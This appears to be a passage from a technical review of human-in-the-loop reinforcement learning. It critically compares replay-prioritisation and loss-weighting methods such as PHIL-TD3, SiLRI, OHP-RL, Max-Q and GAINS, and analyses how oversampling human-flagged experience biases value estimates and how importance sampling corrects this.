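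Wu and colleagues used a network in place of a live person during these training runs. They recorded people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, trained the network to imitate them, and let it take over under fixed conditions. Every algorithm therefore got help under the same rules, which makes the comparison fairer. But the network doesn't tire or lose interest as people do, so the experiments mostly leave out the variation that motivated the method.

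Each algorithm ran five times per task. The most useful baseline, IA-TD3, has the same imitation loss and penalty for needing a takeover as PHIL-TD3 but uses ordinary prioritized replay, so any difference in their results should come from the advantage term. Another baseline, HI-TD3, has the penalty but no imitation loss.

Wu and colleagues claim that PHIL-TD3 improved learning efficiency by over 700% on the left turn and over 120% in congestion, based on how quickly it reached the best final level of any baseline. On the left turn, it matched the best baseline's final average reward in fewer than 50 episodes of a 400-episode run. That is more than eight times as fast, or an improvement of over 700%. In congestion, the measure was the distance the car travelled before the episode ended, and PHIL-TD3 needed 220 episodes. The same calculation gives only 82%, so the basis of the 120% is unclear.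 The choice of measure also matters, because PHIL-TD3 and IA-TD3 were comparable on reward in that task.

After training, the gap was smaller. On the left turn, where the full distance is about 21 metres, PHIL-TD3 averaged 21.28 metres over 50 test drives and IA-TD3 averaged 20.37. They differed mainly in reliability, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres for PHIL-TD3 and 2.58 for IA-TD3, presumably because IA-TD3 still crashed occasionally. PHIL-TD3 also had the highest success rate in all six test scenarios. However, in congestion with more vehicles and more types of vehicle than in training, IA-TD3 travelled slightly further on average, 78.39 metres against 77.29. PHIL-TD3 took only about 3% more computation time than IA-TD3.

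Wu and colleagues then tested the parts of the priority separately. One variant gave human transitions only the advantage term. The other used only TD errors, doubling their weight for human transitions. The TD-error variant learned faster on both tasks, but the advantage variant ended with clearly higher scores. In the full formula, the agent likewise learned quickly but finished lower when the advantage term had a tenth of its normal weight. When the term had a hundred times its normal weight, the agent reached about the same final level as with the default, sometimes more slowly.

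Wu and colleagues moved the advantage-based priorities into a system with separate buffers for human and agent data, and it learned more slowly than the single-buffer version. They suggest that a single buffer is more flexible with small amounts of guidance. But their two-buffer system sampled human data in proportion to the amount stored, so the priorities affected which human transitions it replayed but not how many. In the single-buffer version, the priorities could also raise the share of human data, so the comparison may only show that extra human data helped.

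To simulate an incompetent supervisor, Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the demonstrated actions with random ones. PHIL-TD3's test distances hardly changed, while those of IA-TD3 fell by an average of 2.1%. Wu and colleagues credit the advantage term with steering replay towards the good corrections. This is plausible, but HI-TD3 improved by 3.6% when its guidance got worse, so a difference of 2.1% could easily be noise. Random errors are also easy to detect. A consistent error, such as always braking a little too late, may be harder to detect if the critic has been trained on little data from better driving.

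### When the critic is wrong about the person

The advantage term uses the critic to evaluate the human's action, but people take over largely because the agent hasn't yet learned what to do. Suppose the agent is about to pull into a gap that is too small, and the person brakes. If the true values are 5 for braking and 3 for accelerating, the advantage is 2 and the bonus should be 7.4. If the critic reverses these values, the advantage comes out as −2 and the bonus is 0.14. A constant bonus of 1 would have given this correction a higher priority.

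The TD error can partly make up for this. Suppose the critic correctly values the state after braking at 5.3. If we ignore the reward for the step, the target is about 5.0 with the discount factor of 0.95 that Wu and colleagues used. The estimate was 3, so the TD error is 2.0 and the total priority is about 2.2. The agent will replay the transition fairly often and learn that braking was better than it had estimated.

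This only works if the critic is right about the next state. In a long takeover, the next state may be just as unfamiliar. If the critic values it at 3.2, the target is 3.04, the TD error is 0.04 and the priority is about 0.18. The error is small because the two estimates are consistent, even though both are wrong. The correction will probably keep one of the lowest priorities in the buffer until the value of a successful turn has spread back to it from later transitions.

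Errors are also more likely to make the person's correction look worse than it was than to make it look better. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, some of which it overrates, and the advantage subtracts these inflated values. TD3's pair of critics should reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. In PHIL-TD3 specifically, the algorithm as written also puts the penalty for a takeover in the same transition as the person's first corrective action, so the critic learns a lower value for that action.

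Wu and colleagues' results fit this concern. They explain that the advantage term helps late in training because the critic's comparisons only become useful once it has been trained, whereas the TD error helps from the start. Combining the two therefore makes sense, but the quality measure is weakest early on, when people usually intervene most. The published curves show only rewards and distances, so they don't test the critic's rankings. A direct test would record how often the critic ranks a correction below the agent's action at each stage of training, and compare those rankings with what happened.

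### Reducing the weight of uncertain agent steps

Most later methods that deal with imperfect interventions change the loss instead of the priority. In *Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tian, Kang and colleagues argue that the agent's own steps are less useful when they trigger a takeover, so these steps should count for less than the human steps.

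Their agent estimates its uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of its network and measuring how much the output varies. If the uncertainty $u$ passes a threshold, a person takes over. With $N_m$ agent transitions and $N_h$ human ones in the buffer, the weights are

$$w_{\text{agent},i} = \frac{e^{-u_i}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j}} \cdot \frac{N_m}{N_m+N_h}, \qquad w_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{N_m+N_h}$$

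where the sum covers the agent transitions. The weight multiplies the loss and leaves the sampling probability alone.

For example, three agent steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 get weights of 0.36, 0.24 and 0.15, while one human step gets 0.25. The most uncertain agent step counts for less than the human step, but the most confident one counts for more. The agent weights always average $1/(N_m+N_h)$, which is the human weight, so some agent step always weighs at least as much as a human step. The formula therefore can't keep all the agent weights below the human ones, although Tian and colleagues say that a suitable threshold does this.

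Tian and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. It landed successfully in 84.85% of 4,000 episodes, compared with 74.33% for PHIL-TD3 and 70.05% for an agent without human help. PHIL-TD3 crashed slightly less often (8.3% of episodes versus 9.0%) but ran out of time more often. During early training, the new method used human guidance in 32.9% of interactions, which they report as 8.2% lower than PHIL-TD3. However, the two methods also differ in their learning algorithm and in what triggers a takeover, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the weighting. The design also assumes that the operators act optimally and gives every human step the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

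### Using consistency as a sign of quality

Zhao and colleagues propose SiLRI, which uses the spread of human actions and doesn't need the critic to assess the person. The agent should stay close to human actions where they are consistent and rely more on what it learns from reward where they vary.

SiLRI trains a separate network on the human data to predict the average human action $\beta(s)$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The actor's loss is

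$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\lambda(s)$ is a weight that another network learns for each state. Training raises it when the squared distance between the agent's action and the average human action exceeds a tolerance of $6\sigma_\beta(s) + 0.1$, where $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread of the human actions, and lowers it otherwise. For example, if the squared distance is 0.5 and the spread is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.4, so $\lambda(s)$ rises and pulls the agent more strongly towards the human action. If the spread is 0.2, the tolerance is 1.3, so $\lambda(s)$ falls and the pull weakens.

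SiLRI changes the loss but keeps the sampling ratio fixed, drawing half of each batch from the buffer of human data. In two tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plotted the imitation weight, its average rose above 1 early in training, so imitation dominated. On the cabinet task, it later settled near 0.3, which gives the critic's value about three quarters of the total weight.

The SiLRI experiments covered eight manipulation tasks with two real robot arms. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it reached a stable 100% after 60 minutes, whereas HG-DAgger, which only imitates human corrections, fell to 40% as imperfect interventions accumulated. HIL-SERL never completed that task on its own. The arms had a much larger workspace than in the original HIL-SERL experiments and no limits on rotation, which favours any method with an imitation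 loss to guide exploration.

In an ablation on closing a bin lid, fixing the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 instead of letting it vary gave the same fast start, but performance later dropped as poor interventions accumulated. Without the imitation term, the agent did about as well as the full method but took 13 minutes longer. In the test with the skilled and unskilled operators, SiLRI held a success rate of around 74% late in training, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. Two operators are too few to say much about people in general. They also had written instructions to complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let the robot carry on when it went badly wrong, and step in early only after it had failed that way twice in the same place. Less disciplined supervisors might produce worse data.

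Consistency is only an indirect measure of quality. If an operator always approaches the hook from the same bad angle, the actions have a small spread, so SiLRI will hold the agent to the mistake. When there are two equally good ways round an obstacle, the human actions will scatter even though each is fine, and their average may point straight at the obstacle. The constraint loosens in that case, so the agent may learn something better from the critic, but the imitation term gives little help.

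### Moving the same comparison into the loss

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, return to the comparison that PHIL-TD3 makes, the critic's value for the human action minus its value for the agent's current action. They use it to scale a term in the actor's loss. The buffer stores both the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the agent had proposed when the person took over. For each human transition, the additional loss is

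$$g(s)\left(\lVert \tilde a - a_p\rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w\rVert\right)$$

where $\tilde a$ is the agent's current action. Minimising it moves the agent towards what the person did and away from what the person rejected. The gate $g(s)$ is a network that learns to output the sigmoid of the advantage, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In states where the robot acted on its own, a separate penalty pushes the gate towards zero. Sampling is again a fixed half and half.

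*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* uses the comparison as a switch. The actor imitates either the stored action or its own current action, whichever has the higher value. The three methods respond very differently to the same advantages:

| Advantage of the human action | PHIL-TD3: priority bonus | OHP-RL: target for the gate | Max-Q: action the actor imitates |
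|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Its own |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Tie |
| +2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | The person's |

If the critic outputs −2 when the correct output is +2, the target for OHP-RL's gate is about a seventh of what it should be. PHIL-TD3's bonus is about 1/55 of what it should be, though the exponent $\alpha$ and the TD error reduce the effect on sampling. Under Max-Q, the correction does not influence the actor until the ranking changes.

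Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real robot arm with three tasks: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. Its final success rates without human help were 100%, 70% and 68%, respectively. HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16%, and SiLRI reached 100%, 46% and 66%.

The ablations on the bell task suggest that the critic's comparison wasn't the main reason the method worked. With the gate fixed at 0.5, success fell to 76%. But when Mo and colleagues kept the learned gate and gave it a constant target of 0.5 instead of the sigmoid of the advantage, the robot still succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The gate's ability to close in states the robot also handled on its own seems to have mattered most on this task. The advantage made the movement more efficient. The bell was the easiest of the three tasks, so the comparison may matter more on the others.

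In a second test, on the sandbag task, the operator simulated crude interventions by moving the arm out of danger without guiding it towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and SiLRI's from 66% to 30%. One would expect this weakness from copying the human's actions, because moving the arm away from danger is a sensible correction but a poor demonstration of the task.

Max-Q addresses the unreliable critic more directly. Its critic learns from the discounted reward that the robot collected after a short sequence of actions, without estimating the next state's value. If a takeover led to success, the value of the person's actions rises as soon as the critic trains on them. This avoids the problem in the braking example, where two wrong estimates agreed with each other. The drawback is that the agent's mistake before the takeover also gets credit for the success. According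 to the paper, noisy early estimates can still select bad targets, so Max-Q averages several critics to reduce the noise.

On a simulated peg-insertion task, the best version of Max-Q reached 99% success in 0.32 hours, while HIL-SERL took 3.19 hours to reach 100%. On a real USB task, the reported times were 30 minutes and about 5 hours, respectively. However, the simulation times for every method except HIL-SERL start at the first saved checkpoint, so they leave out part of the training. The real-robot success rates of all six methods also match those on the simulated peg task to the percentage point, which would be unlikely by chance. The paper lists ablations that would separate the effect of the switch from that of the new critic, but leaves them for future work.

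Those experiments also included E2HiL, one of the few recent methods that, like PHIL-TD3, changes the sampling. According to *UniIntervene++*, it selects replay samples by their estimated effect on the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over actions. Selection therefore depends on how a sample would change the agent, and only indirectly on whether the person acted well. In the Max-Q experiments, E2HiL reached 90% on the peg task but only 10% on a second assembly task, where HIL-SERL reached 100%. These results are weak evidence about entropy-guided selection because they come from a competing team and the steps and hours reported for E2HiL are exactly the same on both tasks.

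### When the person steps in at the wrong moment

The methods above mainly measure whether the human's action was good. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of human takeovers. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots, five times each, and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

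The operator's reaction time matters for any method that learns from the moment of a takeover. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the step just before an intervention. If the operator reacts late, the penalty lands on the wrong step, and the same action in the same state may be penalized on one day and not on another. An ordinary critic averages these outcomes into a single number.

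GAINS changes the critic's loss rather than the replay priorities, so that the critic predicts a range of possible returns for each action. During training, the robot considers several actions and picks the one with the highest average over the lowest 70% of its predicted returns. Suppose one action always returns 4, and another returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half. The second has the higher mean, 4.5, but its lowest 70% of outcomes average only about 2.1, so the robot chooses the first. This steers the robot away from actions that might provoke an intervention, but it does not identify which interventions came late.

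In the simulated experiments, people decided when to intervene, but a trained expert program supplied the corrective actions. This separates the effects of bad timing from those of bad corrections. On a task of pushing three boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 44% over RLIF, an earlier method that also penalises interventions, and 67% over HIL-SERL. Removing the pessimistic rule for choosing actions lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. On two easier tasks, GAINS did about as well as AWAC, which imitates stored actions more strongly when the critic rates them higher. With two real robot arms, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

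In the box task, the expert program's corrections may have suited GAINS better than they suited the other methods, because Zhang and colleagues trained that program with GAINS itself. They did so because another algorithm learned the task too slowly and unstably.

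## When does over-representing human-flagged experience teach the agent something false?

An agent can learn something false from flagged experience even when every correction is good and every flag is accurate. Extra replay distorts the value estimate if the person's decision to flag depends on the outcome. If the decision depends only on the state and the action, a table of values still converges to the correct values, though a neural network may not.

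### Flags that depend on the outcome

Suppose a warehouse robot can cut around a blind corner. This causes an accident 10% of the time, with a reward of −10, and otherwise the reward is 0, so the action's expected value is −1. A supervisor flags every accident, and the agent samples each flagged transition five times as often as each unflagged one. Out of 100 stored passes, the 10 accidents count as 50, while the 90 uneventful passes still count as 90. Accidents therefore appear to happen 36% of the time (50/140), and the agent learns a value of about −3.6. If a detour has a value of −2, the robot will take it even though cutting the corner is better on average.

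That error at least makes the robot cautious, whereas flagging successes has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot has started to skid, and a hard swerve saves it 90% of the time but otherwise ends in an accident worth −10, so the swerve is also worth −1 on average. If the supervisor flags only the successful rescues, the robot replays 10 accidents for every 450 rescues. Accidents then make up about 2.2% of the replayed outcomes, and the learned value is about −0.22. The robot underestimates how dangerous a skid is, and may take corners faster because of it.

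In general, if an outcome has probability $p$ and the agent samples it $k$ times as often as the alternative, its apparent probability is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1+(k-1)p}$$

| How much more often the agent samples flagged transitions | Learned value, accidents flagged | Learned value, successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | −1 | −1 |
| 5 times | −3.6 | −0.22 |
| 20 times | −6.9 | −0.06 |
| 499 times | −9.8 | −0.002 |

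The last row uses the ratio from the earlier example, where 2,000 human transitions fill half of every batch. At that ratio, the agent learns almost nothing about the outcome nobody flagged.

Ordinary prioritized replay has the same bias without human involvement. François-Lavet and colleagues describe an action that returns $C$ with a small probability $\epsilon$ and nothing otherwise. The action's true value is $\epsilon C$, but the agent overestimates it because it replays the surprising outcome too often. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that prioritization changes the solution the estimates converge to, even if the policy and the distribution of states stay fixed.

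TD-error priorities partly limit their own bias, however, because as the estimate moves towards the rare outcome, that outcome becomes less surprising and the common one more so. In the accident example, with $\alpha = 0.6$, up-to-date priorities and no importance-sampling weights, the estimate would settle near −2.0. A fixed bonus for flagged accidents does not shrink as the estimate moves. Full importance-sampling weights would return the estimate to −1 in either case.

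All of these examples involve chance. If an action in a given state always ends the same way, its stored transitions all have the same outcome, so flags can't distort the mix of outcomes the agent replays. But an outcome can look random to the agent and not to the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor hears a forklift behind the corner, out of view of the robot's cameras, and flags the pass before anything happens. The robot stores the same state and action as it would if there were no forklift, so the flag still carries information about the outcome.

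Flags can bias what the agent learns, depending on when the system sets them and what the person knew at the time. Zhao and colleagues' SiLRI system stores a marker with each transition that records whether the person or the agent acted. The marker doesn't depend on the result of that step, which makes this kind of bias less likely, though the person may still have seen something the cameras missed.

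Selection by outcome also happens in practice. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), operators watched the robot and then added successful examples of the situations where it often failed. The results depended heavily on the operators' data collection habits. Those examples were used in an imitation loss, which doesn't estimate values and so can't produce this kind of error about risk. A critic trained on the same recordings would learn about the difficult situations mostly from successes.

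### Flags that depend only on the state and action

Now suppose the supervisor flags every pass round the blind corner, whether or not there is an accident. The 10 accidents count as 50 and the 90 uneventful passes count as 450. Accidents still make up 10% of the total, so the learned value is still −1. The agent updates this value five times as often, but towards the same average target. If the agent stores its values in a table, each pair of state and action has its own entry, so the extra updates don't overwrite other values.

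*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) sets out when such a table converges to the correct values. For a finite set of states and actions, the learning rates $\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the priority exponent) must satisfy

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

for every pair, where the sums run over the updates to that pair. The first condition requires infinitely many updates to each pair, and ensures that the steps add up to enough to correct any initial error. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th update of a pair meets both. Neither condition requires the agent to update all pairs equally often, so a supervisor can favour some of them.

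In a finite training run, though, the neglected pairs may get too few updates. Kumar and Nagaraj (2022), in *Introspective Experience Replay*, filled a buffer with 30,000 random moves on a line of 40 positions, with a reward at one end. An agent that always replayed the transitions with the largest TD errors concentrated on positions near the reward and never sampled some of the positions between those and the start. As a result, its value estimate for the starting position didn't reflect the reward. Flags clustered around the end of a task could cause a similar gap.

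To address this, Kumar and Nagaraj also replay the steps leading up to each surprising transition. Their method performed best in 11 of their 13 environments, while ordinary prioritized replay performed best in none. They chose transitions by surprise, but the same method could use transitions flagged by a human.

The convergence proof also assumes that the agent keeps drawing new outcomes from the world, but a buffer contains only past outcomes. If the robot has taken the corner 20 times and had 4 accidents by bad luck, replay alone will lead it to a value of −2, however long it trains. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) proves that a table still converges under uniform replay if the agent also gathers enough real experience. The paper's bound on training time increases with the number of replay updates per real step, because the agent overfits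 the buffer and then needs new experience to correct the error.

Their proof doesn't cover prioritized sampling, but it suggests that keeping human transitions permanently is risky. A lucky run in the demonstrations never leaves the buffer, so the agent can outweigh it only by revisiting the same situations often enough.

### Emphasising the situation without changing the odds

Designers may want the agent to practise around accidents without exaggerating how likely they are. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate these two effects. They call stored transitions with the same state and action *siblings*. Prioritized replay determines how often the agent trains on each group of siblings, but it also determines which outcomes the agent sees within the group. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ siblings, the bias in the average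 target, without importance-sampling weights, is

$$B_g = \sum_{i \in g}\left(\frac{u_i}{s_g} - \frac{1}{n_g}\right)Y_i$$

where $u_i$ is the priority after applying the exponent, $s_g$ is the sum of these numbers over the group, and $Y_i$ is the target. Take ten passes round the corner, one of them an accident with $u = 5$ and the rest with $u = 1$. The sum is 14, so the bias is $(5/14 - 1/10) \times (-10)$, or about −2.6, which is the gap between −1 and −3.6. The bias is zero if all siblings have the same priority, as they do when a flag depends only on the state and action.

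Their simplest remedy, SAMPLE, draws a transition by priority, then replaces it with a randomly chosen sibling. In the example, the agent would train on the corner 1.4 times as often as if nobody had flagged the accident, but accidents would still make up 10% of those passes.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested the effect of over-representation using TD-error priorities, without human flags. In one task, a safe choice always gave a reward of 2, while a risky one gave 100 once in a hundred tries, for an average of only 1. Ordinary prioritized replay kept overestimating the risky choice. Its average reward over training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 for both uniform replay and SAMPLE, though all three eventually learned to make the safe choice. On a slippery 8-by-8 grid with a large penalty for falling into a hole, success rates late in training were 62% for prioritized replay, 86% for uniform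 replay and 87% for SAMPLE.

The experiments also used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, each positive reward had a 2% chance of becoming a large loss and was otherwise increased slightly, so the average reward didn't change. The rare losses resemble accidents, and prioritized replay selects them much as a supervisor might. The table gives the average score over training, measured in the unmodified game.

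| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

SAMPLE undid most of the damage in four of the five games, even though the prioritized agent already used partial importance-sampling weights. But uniform replay did about as well as SAMPLE in most games and clearly better in Freeway. So these experiments show that exaggerating rare outcomes can ruin an agent, but not that prioritizing helps once the exaggeration is gone. Human flags might still be worthwhile because human data are scarce, but these experiments didn't test that.

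SAMPLE also depends on transitions having siblings. Two camera images are almost never identical, so they have to be grouped by similarity. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof did this for MinAtar screens with a separate, fixed network. They note that choosing uniformly among siblings may help little when most groups contain a single transition. A robot's only flagged accident, if it happened in an unusual position, would probably have no siblings. Looser grouping would give it some, but might group dangerous positions with harmless ones.

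The uncertainty-based priority of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues does not need sibling transitions, because it directly lowers the priority of noisy transitions. If a designer then added a constant bonus for flagged accidents, this method would not remove the bias caused by the bonus.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so extra training on flagged states can change its estimates for others. Suppose a small network can't distinguish two camera views. In the first, which a human has flagged, the plug is over the socket and the state is worth 0.8. In the second, the plug is slightly off and the state is worth 0.2. With equal sampling, the network's best single estimate is 0.5, an error of 0.3 for both views. If the agent samples the flagged view five times as often, the estimate becomes 0.7, which reduces the error on that view to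 0.1 but raises the error on the other to 0.5. The agent now estimates the value of a misaligned plug to be nearly the true value of an aligned one, even though the flag depended only on the state and each view has a fixed value.

A larger network could separate the two views and eventually get both right. Schaul and colleagues suggest that prioritization helps with this. The agent quickly learns the states its network represents well, their errors shrink, and replay shifts to the states the network still confuses. This only works if priorities fall as errors fall, and a constant bonus prevents that.

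In an image-classification test, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of half the digits. A classifier trained with prioritized sampling then performed nearly as well on the test set as one for which they had set the weight of the rare digits 100 times higher. Shifting accuracy towards rare cases is useful if their importance in deployment is greater than their share of the data.

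Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, compared the effect of prioritized replay on tables and networks. Their agent estimated the values of 50 states in a row, with a reward only at the far end. With a table, all three versions of prioritized replay learned faster than uniform replay. With a small network, the simplest version, which samples in proportion to the TD error without further safeguards, increased the overall error early in training before reducing it.

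Panahi and colleagues suggest that the agent sampled the rewarded step so often that the network overestimated the values of nearby states, which created new errors and led to still more replay. Computing the targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 500 updates, greatly reduced the spike. But it also slowed the spread of value along the row, so the agent ended up only slightly better than with uniform replay. When the agent had to choose its own actions, none of the prioritized versions consistently beat uniform replay. A constant priority bonus for human-flagged experience would not cause quite the same feedback loop, because it doesn't grow with the error, but overestimates could still spread from heavily replayed rewards.

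*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem for actor-critic agents. A nonzero TD error means the critic is wrong about the current step, the next one, or both, so training the actor on transitions with large errors can push it in a direction that the correct values would not support. Saglam and colleagues instead train the critic on transitions with large errors, the actor on those with small errors, and both on a shared set of uniformly sampled transitions. This method outperformed ordinary prioritized replay in all the simulated control tasks they tested, and they found the uniformly sampled transitions extremely important for stability.

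This is a reason to keep some uniform sampling alongside human-flagged data, as *BEE* does by drawing half of each batch from a buffer that holds all online transitions. Choosing transitions with small TD errors is less reliable for takeovers because two wrong estimates can agree and produce almost no error, as in the earlier braking example.

### Replaying a small set too often

When 2,000 human transitions fill half of every batch, the agent replays each of them about 6,400 times in 100,000 updates. A network can memorise the small set at that rate, including details unrelated to the task. The Minecraft agents that attended to irrelevant blocks in the demonstrations may be an example.

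*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that Q-learning is prone to overfitting, which hurts performance even when the algorithm stores its values in a table. Sampling from a replay buffer reduced overfitting, although the stored data came from older policies. The benefit presumably comes from the variety of data in the buffer, and a heavily replayed human subset doesn't have that variety.

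*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new transitions, it still had not recovered. The paper acknowledges that no practical system would train this way, but it reports similar problems with a relatively small number of updates per step. Long pre-training on a handful of demonstrations is closer to this experiment than mixing them into ordinary replay is, because ordinary replay keeps adding fresh data.

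According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work attributes the lost ability to learn less to early overfitting than to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding and weights that have grown too large. Reducing the share of human-flagged experience later in training may therefore not repair a network that has already lost this ability. One established countermeasure is to reset part of the network.

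### Actions nobody took

Replaying flagged transitions more often improves the agent's value estimates for the actions in them, but it adds no evidence about other actions in the same states. Suppose an operator always takes over just before a robot can push down on a misaligned plug, and corrects it by shifting the plug to the right. The shift is worth 0.72, but the critic values the push at 0.90 because it extrapolates from positions where pushing worked. Replaying the correction a thousand times may bring the critic's estimate for the shift to exactly 0.72, but because the operator always intervenes first, no stored transition shows that the push would have jammed the plug. Unless the agent has an imitation loss such as DQfD's, the actor will keep choosing the push.

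*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which two identical networks learned from the same stream of Atari play, but only one, the active network, controlled the game. The passive network generally failed to learn properly from data that was sufficient for the active one. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active network preferred, but less similar for other actions. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

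The active network can try an action that it overrates and correct its estimate from the result. An agent that trains with human help can do this too, except in states where a person always steps in first. In those states, it is in nearly the same position as the passive network, and prioritizing the takeovers does not change this.

Several recent robot systems give the agent some evidence about what to avoid. *UniIntervene++* describes RLIF as penalizing interventions, which doesn't require the person's correction to be nearly optimal. But the penalty reflects a judgment about the robot's recent behaviour and doesn't show what would have happened without the takeover. Mo and colleagues' OHP-RL stores rejected actions and uses them to help steer the actor, but the critic's ordinary update uses only the action the robot carried out.

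Other methods keep the agent close to actions for which it has data. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* argues that one common version always imitates actions from the buffer. When the buffer mixes human and robot behaviour, the policy keeps being pulled between the two, even after it outperforms both. Max-Q avoids this by imitating selectively, but its comparison of actions can favour an untried one whose value is overestimated.

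The cautious action choice that Zhang and colleagues use in GAINS doesn't reliably solve this either, because a critic can predict a narrow range of good returns for an action it has no data on. The surest way to correct an overrated action is to let the robot try it where a mistake does little harm, such as in a simulator or with a soft dummy connector. Where no such trial is possible, the designer has to supply the missing value directly, as ReF-HIL does with fixed penalties for states from which the robot can't recover.

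## What does importance sampling correct, and what does it leave uncorrected?

Importance-sampling weights are the standard remedy for the bias that oversampling causes. They shrink the update from each transition in proportion to how much the agent oversamples it. They therefore remove the extra influence that the designer meant to give human-flagged experience by raising its priority.

### The weight and its schedule

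Schaul and colleagues give transition $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer and $P(i)$ is the chance of drawing this one. Under uniform sampling $P(i)$ is $1/N$, so every weight is 1. A transition that the agent draws five times as often as that gets a weight of 1/5 if $\beta$ is 1. The agent multiplies the TD error by the weight before it updates the network. At $\beta = 0$ there is no correction, and at $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete.

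Rarely drawn transitions can get very large weights. A transition that the agent draws a hundredth as often as under uniform sampling would have a weight of 100, and a single update that large could destabilize the network. Schaul and colleagues therefore divide all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only shrink updates. This keeps the ratios between weights but makes the average update smaller. The largest weight grows as $\beta$ rises, so raising $\beta$ also acts somewhat like lowering the learning rate. If an implementation divides by the largest weight in each batch instead of the largest in the whole buffer, the divisor changes from batch to batch and the correction is no longer exact.

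In the version of the method that uses the priority formula given earlier, $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.4 to 1 over training. Schaul and colleagues reasoned that early bias does little harm because the policy, the states it visits, and the value estimates used in the targets are all still changing. An unbiased estimate of a target is of little use if the target will soon be out of date. Bias matters more near the end of training, when the values should settle.

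They presented this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. They compared full correction throughout training with no correction on a few Atari games. Full correction slowed early learning, but it lowered the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy and sometimes gave better final scores. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, added ordinary prioritized replay to TD3, the algorithm on which PHIL-TD3 builds. The average score fell from 6,437 to 5,629 on the hardest of five simulated movement tasks, controlling a humanoid body, and did not clearly change on the other four. They attribute the drop to the bias that remains while $\beta$ is below 1. With a squared-error loss, this bias pulls the estimates towards outliers.

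### Full correction cancels the emphasis

Suppose the agent draws a flagged transition $k$ times as often as an unflagged one. The flagged transition's weight is then $k^{-\beta}$ times the other's. Over many batches, its influence relative to the unflagged one is the product of the two:

$$k \cdot k^{-\beta} = k^{1-\beta}$$

| How much more often the agent draws the flagged transition | Net emphasis, $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.6$ | $\beta = 1$ |
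|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 15.8 times (DQfD, both TD errors zero) | 15.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 499 times (2,000 human transitions filling half of each batch) | 499 | 42 | 12 | 1 |

The last column holds whatever the priorities are. If $g_i$ is the update that transition $i$ would produce without a weight, the average weighted update at $\beta = 1$, before normalisation, is

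$$\sum_i P(i) \cdot \frac{1}{N P(i)} \cdot g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i$$

The sampling probabilities cancel, leaving the average under uniform sampling. This holds whether the priority came from a TD error, a constant bonus or PHIL-TD3's advantage term, and even if it was out of date, because $P(i)$ is the probability the sampler actually used.

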